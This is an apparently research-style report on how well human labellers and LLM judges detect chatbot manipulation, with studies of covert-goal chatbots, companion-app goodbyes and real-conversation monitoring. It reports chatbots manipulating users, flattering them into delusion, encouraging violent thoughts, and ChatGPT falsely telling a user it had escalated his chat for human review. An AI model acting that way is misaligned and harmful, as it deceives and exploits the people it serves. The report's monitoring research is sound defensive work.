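The method starts with a rough guess at the correct labels, such as the majority vote. It uses that guess to estimate how often each labeller misses manipulation and how often each flags harmless turns. It then recalculates the probability that each turn is manipulative, giving more weight to labellers who seem accurate, and repeats the two steps until the estimates stop changing.

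If three people had the error rates in the 10,000-turn example, the method would ideally arrive at these probabilities:

| Labellers who flag the turn | Probability that it is manipulative |
|---|---|
| One of three | 2% |
| Two of three | 77% |
| All three | 99.8% |

These probabilities are much more informative than a majority label. Researchers could use them to score a monitor, penalizing it less for disagreeing with a two-to-one vote than with a unanimous one.

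The standard version assumes that each turn has one right answer and that, given that answer, labellers make mistakes independently of one another. Both assumptions are doubtful for manipulation. If Ana, Tom and Sam all misread the same definition, their agreement makes them look accurate, and the method gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1. If Sam has stricter standards than the others about sales pressure, the method records that view as a high rate of false flags. It therefore works better when labellers disagree because some of them overlooked a fact than when they disagree about values.

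Guerdan and colleagues try to separate lapses of attention from real differences of opinion. Their model allows for several reasonable answers, but it assumes that all labellers make errors at the same rate, which would be wrong for a team with one tired or poorly trained labeller.

### Is a judge good enough once it matches human agreement?

Researchers often argue that a classifier is good enough if it agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. This is more sensible than demanding a fixed score, because no labeller, human or machine, can agree closely with people who disagree among themselves. A company that would have accepted another trained person's labels also seems to have little reason to reject a cheaper classifier whose labels are just as close to everyone else's.

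The comparison has to be fair, however. In *Do LLMs Rewrite History?*, Ortu, Yook and colleagues (2026) asked five people to label 30 responses about contested historical events. Agreement among the five people, measured by AC1, was 0.560. Agreement between their majority answer and the majority answer of three LLM judges was 0.724. Ortu and colleagues concluded that their use of judges was "well-justified".

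Majority labels are less noisy than individual labels. Suppose every person and every model were right 80% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people would agree on 68% of items, but a majority of three models would agree with a majority of five people on 85%. The models would seem more reliable than the people even though each model was only as accurate as each person. The alternative annotator test avoids this error by comparing the model being tested and one left-out person with the same remaining labellers.

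Even a fair comparison sets a low bar when people agree poorly. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a judge that answered at random passed in 62% to 92% of runs when human agreement was below an alpha of 0.05, but never passed when it was above 0.1. They recommend using their test only when alpha is at least 0.2. That threshold would exclude negging, which had an alpha of 0.17 among Contro and colleagues' labellers, while guilt-tripping and emotional blackmail would only just qualify. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could choose weak labellers to make a model look good.

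Agreement scores also don't show the direction of errors. Ana and Tom each flagged 40 of 1,000 turns, with 20 in common, so they disagreed on 40 turns but reported the same amount of manipulation. A monitor that flagged all 40 of Ana's turns and 40 more would also disagree with her on 40 turns. Its kappa with Ana would be about 0.65, well above Tom's 0.48, even though it would report twice as much manipulation as either person.

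In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) found a strong bias of this kind in a September study of two small models run on local computers. Nine people rated the quality of 300 answers from a very small language model on a scale of 0 to 100. Each judge scored every answer three times using the same written criteria.

| | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Gave exactly the same score all three times | 97.3% of answers | 92.3% of answers |
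| Correlation with the average human score | 0.275 | 0.340 |
| Average size of error | 27.71 points | 18.64 points |
| Average error, counting direction | +23.04 points | +9.54 points |

The human raters agreed almost perfectly (average correlation 0.967), so disputed labels can't explain the judges' poor results. Most of Llama's error came from scoring answers too high. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct its average but not its ranking of the answers, which barely resembled the human ranking. Both models are old and small, and the task was to judge quality, so these numbers don't predict how a current judge would label manipulation. They do show that getting the same answer on repeated tests doesn't establish that the answer is right.

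A judge may also reach the same verdicts as people for different reasons. In February, Petrova and Burden (2026) built 904 test scenarios for language models in *Pressure Reveals Character*, 239 of them about manipulation. Each scenario listed desirable behaviours ("pass criteria") and problematic ones ("fail criteria"). To check the main judge, Claude Opus 4.5, the researchers recruited 50 people and selected 50 scenarios. Five of these people and the judge scored the model's behaviour in each selected scenario from 1 to 5 and marked which criteria applied.

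Agreement on the scores was good. The human scores had an alpha of 0.73, and the judge's scores correlated at 0.84 with the average human score for each scenario. The judge's F1 against the human majority was 0.69 on the pass criteria but only 0.11 on the fail criteria, so the judge and the people hardly ever flagged the same problem.

The low figure may partly reflect the test. The judge rated only 8 of the 50 scenarios as clear failures, so there may have been few fail criteria to agree about. Petrova and Burden also suggest that the criteria or the labelling form may have been unclear. Still, fail criteria are the part most like a monitor's output, and a high correlation between overall scores won't help a reviewer decide what the company should fix.

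### What a validation report should contain

A single score can't show whether a monitor's apparent mistakes are its own or the labellers'. A useful report on a manipulation monitor would let readers investigate that for themselves. It would include:

- **The labellers and their instructions.** Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to describe labellers' expertise, training and guidelines. For manipulation, the report should add which facts the labellers could see, such as the app's price history, and whether they saw the monitor's answer first.
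- **How the team chose the test conversations.** A random sample of 300 turns from the 10,000 would contain about three manipulative ones, so the team will need to add likely cases. It should report results for the random and added turns separately, and also for clear and borderline cases, since Google DeepMind's judge did so much worse on the latter.
- **Every person's labels.** Majority votes alone don't let anyone recalculate agreement, fit a model of labellers' errors or see how opinion was divided.
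- **Human and monitor agreement, measured in the same way.** The report should give both for each tactic, with margins of error and the four counts behind each figure. If it uses a pass-or-fail test, it should justify the allowance and show that a monitor that flags nothing would fail.
- **False flags and misses, counted separately.** Readers need to see whether the monitor flags more or less than people do overall. These counts are also the starting point for correcting estimated rates of manipulation.
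- **A check of the evidence.** Reviewers should say whether the monitor named the right tactic and quoted the right sentence, as well as whether the conversation deserved a flag.
- **Repeated runs.** The team should run the monitor again on the same turns, and with small changes to its prompt, and report how many labels change.

The report should also include a second review of some of the labels by people who have more time and more facts. These reviewers need to check a sample of the turns on which the monitor and the labeller agree, as well as turns on which they disagree. In the 10,000-turn example, reviewing only the disagreements would show that the flawless monitor was right, because all 218 are the labeller's mistakes. But it would miss every error of the monitor that learned the broad rule about deadlines, because the labeller made the same 150 wrong flags and 20 misses.

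Test conversations with known facts would also help. A team could write pairs of sales chats that differ only in whether the deadline is real or invented, and give the classifier the price list for both. Nobody would have to vote on which deadline was fake. People might still disagree about whether the honest version was too pushy, and the report should record that disagreement separately.

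## Do labelled tactics show that anyone was influenced?

A monitor that labelled every tactic correctly would still only describe what the chatbot wrote. In the meal-planning conversation, the user subscribed after the chatbot mentioned a deadline, a favour and some experts, but they might have subscribed anyway. To find out whether statements like these influence people, researchers have to compare people who saw them with similar people who didn't.

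### More tactics, similar outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues made this kind of comparison at Google DeepMind, in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. The topics were public policy, investments and health supplements. Participants rated their opinion from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated it again. The researchers also offered them ways to act on their opinion, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus payment.

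The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. The first talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was instructed to pursue a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, using specific manipulative cues. The second talked to the same model, also with a covert goal, but it was not told to use the cues and was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The third read information cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments compared a biased chatbot with biased reading material.

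The LLM judge counted cues only in the policy conversations. The outcome percentages below come from the published counts:

| Public policy experiments | Told to use cues | Covert goal only | Information cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot responses containing a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | – |
| Strengthened their view, among people who began neutral or on the favoured side | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Switched sides, among people who began opposed | 49% | 46% | 31% |
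| Signed a petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Agreed to donate | 15% | 15% | 12% |

The share of responses with a cue more than tripled when the chatbot was instructed to manipulate, but every outcome differed by less than four percentage points between the two chatbots, and none of those differences was statistically significant. Both chatbots did better than the cards on every outcome except donations.

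These results don't prove that the extra cues had no effect. For switching sides, the margin of error runs from about 2 points in favour of the covert-goal chatbot to about 10 points in favour of the one told to use cues. The groups' exposure to cues also differed less than you'd expect from the chatbots' instructions. If cues occurred independently at those rates, at least one would appear in 84% of five-response conversations with the chatbot told to use them, and in 37% with the covert-goal chatbot. Even if seeing a cue raised someone's chance of switching sides by 10 points, the groups would differ by only about 5 points, a difference this experiment could easily fail to detect.

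The results for investments and supplements were more mixed. The chatbot with explicit instructions did significantly better on three of the eight outcomes. It more often strengthened people's investment preferences (49% against 42%) and supplement preferences (59% against 50%), and more often persuaded them to switch supplements (55% against 41%). But nobody counted cues in these conversations, and only the covert-goal chatbot was told not to deceive. The advantage could therefore have come from false claims rather than the listed cues.

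### Which tactics change what people do?

Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether specific cues were associated with specific outcomes in the policy conversations. People were less likely to move towards the chatbot's position, or act on it, in conversations with appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs when the chatbot maligned a group of people or raised doubts about the user's surroundings, for example by questioning the news media.

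These are only correlations, and the chatbot chose when to use each cue. If it used guilt mostly when someone kept disagreeing, guilt would correlate with failure even if it helped slightly. The topic might also affect the correlations. One US policy was about ending federal funding for public broadcasters, where doubts about the media are part of the argument. If opinions on that policy were easier to change, sowing doubt would seem more effective than it was.

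The researchers didn't correct these correlations for multiple tests. Eight cues and four outcomes allow up to 32 correlations, and one or two of 32 would look significant by chance. Labelling errors could also hide real effects, since the judge was unreliable on borderline cases. In Google DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) suggests that some tactics may be more likely to lead to harmful outcomes but says this needs further research.

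A better test is to assign the tactic at random. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) did this with 1,161 people in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. Each person chatted with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then sent it a goodbye message. The researchers randomly selected the chatbot's reply and measured how much longer the person stayed, up to a limit of ten minutes.

| Chatbot's reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
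|---|---|---|
| A neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |
| A description of grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| A complaint that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving so soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| A plea that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |

All five manipulative replies kept people in the conversation longer, so a labelled tactic can change behaviour. But the size of the effect didn't match how manipulative the replies sound. The hint about one more thing worked best, and a labeller might well give it a lower score than the plea or the grabbed arm. Each tactic had only one scripted reply, so some of the differences may be due to the exact wording.

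People who stay longer may still want to leave. De Freitas and colleagues examined 250 conversations in which people did reply, and about 75% of them repeated that they wanted to go. Questionnaire responses suggested that people sent the extra messages out of curiosity and anger, with no sign that guilt contributed. A monitor could therefore correctly label the plea "guilt" even if guilt wasn't why the user stayed.

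### Can a detector tell how far someone moved?

Shen and colleagues used PUPPET, their dataset of 1,035 advice conversations with GPT-4o, to test whether existing detection methods could estimate how much a conversation had changed someone's beliefs. Before and after the conversation, each person used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate a statement related to their question. One such statement was that investing more money is generally beneficial, even in high-risk investments.

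Ratings changed by an average of 15.7 points, counting moves in either direction. The odds of moving towards the harmful belief were about twice as high when the chatbot had a harmful hidden goal. The chatbots with hidden goals were also instructed to use manipulative tactics, so this doesn't show whether the goals or the instructions caused the shift.

The researchers used prompts from earlier work to have GPT-4o score every conversation. They count four scoring methods, but their results list five. Two came from the projects on film dialogue (*MentalManip*) and courtroom dialogue (*CLAIM*). The other three were PersuSafety, a test for unethical persuasion; AI-LieDar, a test of truthfulness; and a set of ethics ratings.

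| Score | Correlation with the size of belief change |
|---|---|
| PersuSafety: how persuasive the chatbot is, from 1 to 5 | 0.137 |
| PersuSafety: whether it uses any unethical strategy | −0.023 |
| Ethics ratings: average for truthfulness, authenticity and fairness | −0.021 |
| AI-LieDar | 0.007 |
| *CLAIM*: whether the conversation is manipulative | 0.039 |
| *MentalManip*: whether the conversation is manipulative | −0.022 |

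Only the first correlation was statistically significant, and it accounts for less than 2% of the variation in belief change. The score behind it rates overall persuasiveness, so it is also the least like a tactic label. With 1,035 conversations, the margin of error on each correlation is about 0.06 either way, so the other scores were at most weakly related to belief change.

The test was somewhat unfair to the detectors because it measured the size of the change and ignored its direction. A user who was put off by a sales pitch counted the same as one who was persuaded by it to the same degree. But a monitor's operator would want to tell those two users apart, and the detectors' scores aren't designed to do that either.

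Shen and colleagues then asked four language models to predict each person's final rating directly from the conversation and the starting rating. The correlations between predicted and actual change in rating were between 0.38 and 0.46. Adding the person's demographic details and personality scores made little difference, except for one model.

These correlations look much better than the detectors', but the models had each person's starting rating, which a deployed monitor wouldn't normally have. That rating alone helps to predict the direction of change, because someone who starts at 95 can rise by only five points but can fall by 95.

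The predictions were also too inaccurate to be much use for judging individual users. GPT-4o, the best of the four models, was wrong by 14.3 points on average, compared with 15.7 for predicting "no change" for everyone. Llama 3.1 was wrong by 16.6. Newer models might do better, but they would need to beat the "no change" prediction by much more before anyone relied on them to identify influenced users.

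### Influence without the listed tactics

A chatbot can also persuade people by giving them many facts. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models try to change the political opinions of 76,977 UK adults. They randomly varied the persuasion strategy in the model's prompt. An instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible.

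Two strategies from psychology did worse than the basic instruction: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which invites people to reflect on their own experiences. Across all conditions, the number of checkable claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness. The researchers didn't assign that number at random, so other features of fact-heavy replies, such as a confident tone, may explain part of the relationship.

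Many of the claims were false. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. But the false claims don't seem to explain the persuasion. Among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more false ones weren't more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues also told one model to fabricate information, which didn't significantly increase persuasion. This was a weak test, though, because the model's share of inaccurate claims rose by only 2.5 percentage points.

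A monitor that looks for Google DeepMind's eight cues could miss this kind of influence entirely. If the meal-planning chatbot listed a dozen true advantages of Premium but never mentioned that the free version had ten of them, it would give the user a false picture of what they'd be paying for without using guilt, fear, urgency or any of the other cues. The message would look like rational persuasion, because each fact is a reason the user can weigh. To call it manipulation, a labeller would have to know what the chatbot left out.

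Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested whether a chatbot needs a list of tactics to influence people. They asked 233 people to choose between options in invented situations, such as buying a fitness tracker or handling a conflict with a friend. Each situation had one option that was best for the participant and three that were harmful. Participants rated the options, discussed them with a version of GPT-4o, and rated them again.

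| Version of the chatbot | Moved to a harmful option: financial choices | Moved to a harmful option: emotional choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Hidden goal | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Hidden goal and a list of manipulation strategies | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The table uses the figures from the results section; the abstract gives slightly different ones for financial choices (35.8% for the neutral version and 62.3% for the hidden goal). Either way, the hidden goal had a large effect and the list of strategies had no visible additional effect. But the groups were small, and with 38 people in each of the two manipulative groups for financial choices, the strategies could have made a difference of more than ten points in either direction without being detected.

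Sabour and colleagues conclude that hidden objectives are enough to influence people, but tactics may still have played a part in that influence. Both manipulative versions had instructions to consider the user's emotions and personality and then select a strategy. The version without a list of tactics could have used the same tactics anyway, and a good monitor might have found them in its replies.

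The strategies that the other version used from its list are a bigger problem for monitors. Urgency appeared in only 3.0% of its replies about financial choices and guilt-tripping in 2.4%, but "pleasure induction", or making the user feel good, appeared in 29.8%. Most lists that monitors use concentrate on unpleasant pressure, so they might miss much of what this chatbot did. Users' opinions wouldn't make up for this, because more than three-quarters of the people who talked to a manipulative version described it as helpful.

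### Is a failed attempt worth detecting?

Manipulative tactics are arguably worth detecting even if they influence nobody. Akbulut and colleagues and El-Sayed and colleagues both hold that manipulation does process harm whether or not it succeeds. Attempted fraud is similarly wrong even when the victim sees through it.

Labelling tactics is also practical because a developer can observe what a model writes before releasing it, while harm to users may appear only afterwards, and researchers can't ethically cause serious harm to study it. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest that cue counts could serve as an early warning if they predict influence, but their results so far provide little evidence that the counts do.

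El-Sayed and colleagues define manipulation by a message's likely effects on people's beliefs and decision-making. If guilt appeals usually just annoy people, some may not meet this definition. Someone who defines manipulation by the attempt would still count them as manipulation.

A defender of the definition could reply that a cue can impair someone's decision-making without changing their beliefs. For example, a frightened user might stop comparing prices but still not subscribe. A user who does change their mind may have heard a good argument, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". None of these experiments directly measured how well people reasoned, so they can't show whether the cues impaired decision-making as the definition describes.

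The argument from process harm justifies using tactic labels to judge a chatbot's conduct. It doesn't justify using them to measure what happened to users:

| Purpose of the monitoring | Are accurate tactic labels enough? |
|---|---|
| Enforcing a rule against fake deadlines | Yes, if someone also checks the deadlines |
| Checking whether an update makes a chatbot attempt manipulation more often | Yes, if both versions face similar users and the same judge |
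| Estimating how many users a chatbot misled | No, because some would have made the same choice anyway |
| Showing that a safety fix protects users | No, because fewer attempts may not mean less influence |
| Declaring a chatbot with few flags safe | No, because it may persuade through selective facts or flattery |

The fourth row matters most for companies that want to report progress. In the policy experiments, the covert-goal chatbot used cues in 71% fewer responses than the one told to manipulate, but people's opinions moved almost as often. A company that achieved the same reduction could truthfully say that its chatbot attempted manipulation less, even if users were not much better protected.

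Tactic counts also aren't enough to judge how dangerous a model could be. King says that Google DeepMind's safety framework now includes an exploratory threshold for models that people could misuse to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in ways that could lead to severe harm. Testing for that ability requires evidence of how people respond, and King cautions that behaviour in these experiments doesn't necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

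Companies can get more realistic evidence from their own products. The meal-planning company could remove the deadline message for a random half of its users, then compare how many in each half subscribe and how many soon cancel. A clear difference would show that the message influences people, though not whether it manipulates them.

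## How are real conversations monitored now, and what do the rules require?

AI companies and outside researchers run classifiers over real conversations. The published results are mostly counts of flattery, dependence and distress, which only partly overlap with manipulation. EU law prohibits some manipulation by AI systems, but a label on a transcript can't establish everything needed to prove a violation.

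### Anthropic's study of 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed about 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would lead someone to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values.

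This overlaps with manipulation, but it isn't a list of tactics. If someone sends a new partner only messages written by Claude, all unchanged, the codebook counts that as potential disempowerment even if Claude never pressured anyone. In the meal-planning conversation, an invented deadline might count as a distortion of the user's beliefs, but the line about the free plan doesn't fit any of the three categories well.

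The codebook grades each category as none, mild, moderate or severe:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude lets a minor factual error stand | Claude confirms a delusion or supplies invented facts |
| Value judgements | The user occasionally asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user routinely hands moral judgements to Claude |
| Actions | The user asks for advice on a small decision | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

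Longer instructions tell the judge to consider how often the behaviour occurs, how much is at stake and how confidently Claude speaks. For example, Claude can guess that a friend might be upset, but stating as fact what the friend is secretly thinking counts as reality distortion, because Claude can't know that. Role play and faulty code don't count. Four further scales cover conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating Claude as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and personal vulnerability.

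A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations of little relevance, such as technical work, and those in which the user had malicious aims. This left 110,233 conversations, about 7% of the total. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, graded these on all seven scales and described the behaviour behind the grades. Software then grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group. The researchers could therefore study patterns without reading users' conversations, but they couldn't open a flagged conversation to check whether the label was right.

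They tested the labels on different material, conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. One person graded 50 of these on the seven scales, for 350 grades in total. Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same grade 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time.

The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because on a four-level scale a judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level of the human grade except in severe cases. Neither figure is corrected for chance, and only one person did the grading, so the test can't show whether a second person would have agreed. To get enough severe cases to study, the researchers included many conversations that an earlier classifier had labelled severe. As a result, the test is little help in estimating how often the judge wrongly flags ordinary conversations.

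In a separate test on 5,000 rated conversations, the first filter discarded about 12% of those that the full set of classifiers graded moderate or severe on at least one scale. This suggests that the published rates are somewhat too low, if the filter made similar mistakes on the main sample. The test compares one model with another, so it doesn't show how many cases both would miss.

Distortion of beliefs was the most common severe form of potential disempowerment, at 0.076% of conversations, or roughly one in 1,300. Severe vulnerability appeared more often, in about one in 300. Including moderate cases, the rate of potential disempowerment reached about 8% in conversations about relationships and lifestyle but stayed below 1% in software development, which made up about 40% of use. An overall rate can therefore fall just because more people use a chatbot for programming.

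These rates are best read as orders of magnitude. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating them as precise, and because the label is so rare, many of the flags could be mistakes even if the classifier wrongly flags only a very small share of harmless conversations.

One scale, "authority projection", is supposed to identify users who treat Claude as their superior. But the second most common pattern among the flagged conversations was the reverse, with users making Claude call them "Master" or act as their servant. The judge seems to have detected hierarchical language without always identifying who was in charge. A manipulation monitor could make a similar mistake by flagging a chatbot that quotes a scammer's threat in order to warn the user.

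The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred, such as a user regretting a message that Claude had written. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They call these figures likely lower bounds, because people who come to regret something often don't return to tell the chatbot. However, they had checked the classifiers behind these figures against only a handful of real examples, so false positives could also make the figures too high.

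In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, those the judge flagged as having moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs up than average in all three categories. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average when users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that didn't fit their values, actions they often said they regretted.

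These ratings mean that a company can't rely on complaints to find such cases, and that training a chatbot to earn good ratings could make them more common. The ratings don't prove that people prefer to be disempowered, because users rated whole conversations and nobody knows how they would have rated a more cautious reply.

The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't identify the cause. Claude's behaviour may have changed, different people may have started leaving ratings, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems. Any company that tracks manipulation over time will face the same difficulty, because the mix of conversations changes along with the chatbot.

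### Conversations that went badly wrong

A random sample contains few severe cases, so other researchers have started from people who say a chatbot harmed them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, March 2026) examined 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 such users, many of whom came from a support group. Every user's logs showed signs of delusional thinking.

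The team read samples of the logs and drew up 53 codes, later reduced to 28. Some codes apply to the user, such as expressing suicidal thoughts, and others to the chatbot, such as claiming to be sentient. Each has a definition and up to 12 examples of what does and doesn't count. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched a code, using the three previous messages as context. For most codes, the team counted a score of 7 or more as a match. They raised the threshold to 9 for codes about harm to reduce false flags, accepting that they would miss more cases.

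To check the labels, the researchers annotated 560 messages themselves. Agreement between the model and the researchers (kappa 0.566) was not far below agreement among the researchers (0.613). This supports using the model to describe broad patterns in these logs, but it is weaker support for any one code, because 560 messages spread evenly over 28 codes would provide only 20 each. The researchers had also spent three rounds comparing their labels with the model's and revising the codebook, which probably raised agreement.

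Markers of sycophancy, or excessive agreement and flattery, appeared in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of messages. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Conversations also tended to continue much longer after either side expressed romantic interest or friendship.

These percentages describe 19 people whom the researchers selected because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how common such conversations are. Moore and colleagues note that their codes aren't unique to delusional conversations. A chatbot might flatter people nearly as often when it helps with their cover letters, and then the 80% figure wouldn't help identify users in danger. Because the model had only three earlier messages as context, it could easily miss influence that built up over several days.

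OpenAI had already built classifiers for some of the same behaviour. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) describe a set of 25 in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. Each is a prompt containing one question for a language model, such as whether the chatbot has called the user by a pet name like "honey". The model can answer yes, no or unsure.

Five of the classifiers check a whole conversation for broad themes such as loneliness or dependence. If they find a relevant theme, up to 20 narrower classifiers look for specific behaviour by the user or the chatbot. The researchers applied all the classifiers to more than three million ChatGPT conversations without anyone reading them, and OpenAI published the prompts.

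In the standard version, a conversation receives a label if any of its messages does. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that this favours false positives in long conversations. If a classifier wrongly flagged 1% of messages, and the errors were independent, it would flag about 63% of harmless 100-message conversations. The team had checked each classifier only on a small set of internal examples, and they regard the results as descriptive statistics, not as reliable judgements about individual conversations.

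In October 2025, Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, tried the published classifiers on one extreme case. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) analysed more than a million words of conversation between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks, a Canadian business owner. Over about three weeks, ChatGPT had convinced Brooks that he had made a great mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him.

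The classifiers flagged "unwavering agreement" in more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages and praise for Brooks's uniqueness in more than 90%, according to Landymore in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*. TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that the sample was 200 messages. Because the percentages count messages, a single false flag doesn't mark the whole conversation. But they are still a model's labels on a small part of one conversation already known to have gone wrong. To use the classifiers as an alarm, OpenAI would also need to know how often they flag ordinary conversations.

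The case is better evidence about what happens after a classifier flags a conversation. Adler told Fortune that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the excessive validation, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop" (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher’s study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). OpenAI had published the classifiers as research tools and hadn't committed to using them on its live product. It replied that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

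User reports didn't work either. Like flags from a monitor, they help only if someone with authority reads them. When Brooks asked ChatGPT to report itself, it told him it had sent the conversation for human review, which it couldn't do. He then wrote to OpenAI's support team, which first sent advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him.

### Goodbyes on companion apps

De Freitas and colleagues' experiment on how long people stayed after a manipulative goodbye took its messages from an earlier part of the same project, which tested six popular AI companion apps. The researchers used GPT-4o to simulate the user for four exchanges, then sent a goodbye message and recorded the app's reply.

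They collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers read the replies, agreed on six categories of manipulation, and then labelled every reply:

| App | Replies labelled manipulative |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The paper's headline figure of 37% is the average for the first five apps. The average would be 31% if it included Flourish, a wellness app the researchers chose as a contrast. The most common tactic was making users feel that they were leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something they would miss, ignoring the goodbye, and describing physical restraint.

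Agreement was very high, with an alpha between 0.91 and 1 for each app, but the task made agreement easier. Labellers read one reply at a time and already knew that the user had just said goodbye, so they didn't have to search a long conversation or guess what the reply was responding to. They had also devised the categories themselves, from these same replies. The researchers analysed only replies on which both labellers agreed.

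The result is encouraging for monitor design because it suggests people can label manipulation consistently if the monitor covers a particular moment when the user's wishes are clear. For the meal-planning app, that moment might be the chatbot's first reply after a user asks for time to think.

The percentages apply only when a user says goodbye. The researchers found goodbyes in 11.5% to 23.2% of real conversations, depending on which of three chatbots people used: Flourish, the older Cleverbot or one from an earlier study. If users of the five apps said goodbye in 12% of conversations, and the apps responded to them as they did to GPT-4o, about 4% of conversations would contain one of these replies.

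### Tests before release and monitoring in use

Before releasing a chatbot, a company can stage conversations, tell the chatbot to manipulate people, and check its claims against known facts. Monitoring after release covers the people and situations that the tests left out, but the company often won't know whether a deadline the chatbot mentioned was real or what a user would otherwise have done. Good results in testing don't guarantee good results in monitoring, or the reverse.

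The three companies handle manipulation differently. Google DeepMind treats it partly as a dangerous ability, which is why its safety framework has the exploratory threshold. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the abilities its Preparedness Framework tracks. It said it would instead deal with it through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. In October 2025, it announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models.

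Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Claude shouldn't influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason, and may appeal to emotion only when the appeal is accurate and relevant. It adds a rough test: if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. This test is close to the idea of manipulation as hidden influence. It gives a model useful guidance, but a labeller who sees only the transcript would find it hard to apply.

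The figures that companies have published about real use don't measure how often chatbots break rules against manipulation. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.07% of ChatGPT's users showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, and that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, according to Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis*. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so the second figure would be at least 1.2 million people.

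Those numbers measure the state of users, not what the chatbot did to them. A chatbot can give excellent help to someone who arrives in distress, or pressure a contented user into buying a subscription. Georgetown Law (2025) also criticised OpenAI for not explaining in detail how it identified these conversations. OpenAI had warned that later measurements might not be comparable, so even a large fall might not mean that users were better off.

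Companies have systems that can act on flags as conversations happen. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that check text, images and audio in real time, along with human reviewers, to find and block harmful material such as child sexual abuse imagery. Software can identify some of that material by comparing uploads with a list of known files. No such list could settle whether "Experts recommend Premium" is manipulative, so using these systems to detect manipulation would lead to many more disputable decisions.

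### What EU law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain uses of AI outright, and the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The part on manipulation, Article 5(1)(a), has several elements, and a violation requires all of them:

| Legal element | What a correct transcript label can support | What else an investigator would need |
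|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | That the chatbot used certain words, and how often | The facts behind its claims, its instructions and its test results |
| The aim or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing someone's ability to make an informed decision | Little, unless the user describes being confused or pressured | Evidence of the company's aim, or experiments on how users decide |
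| The person takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken | That a decision followed the message | A comparison with similar people who didn't see the message |
| The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to | Sometimes the kind of harm at risk, such as stopping a medicine | Medical, financial or other evidence of how serious it is |

A tactic label is most useful for the first element. If a monitor flags the same deadline as false in 10,000 conversations, always just after the user hesitates, that is much better evidence of a technique than a single instance. Someone still has to check that the deadline is false and that the labels are right.

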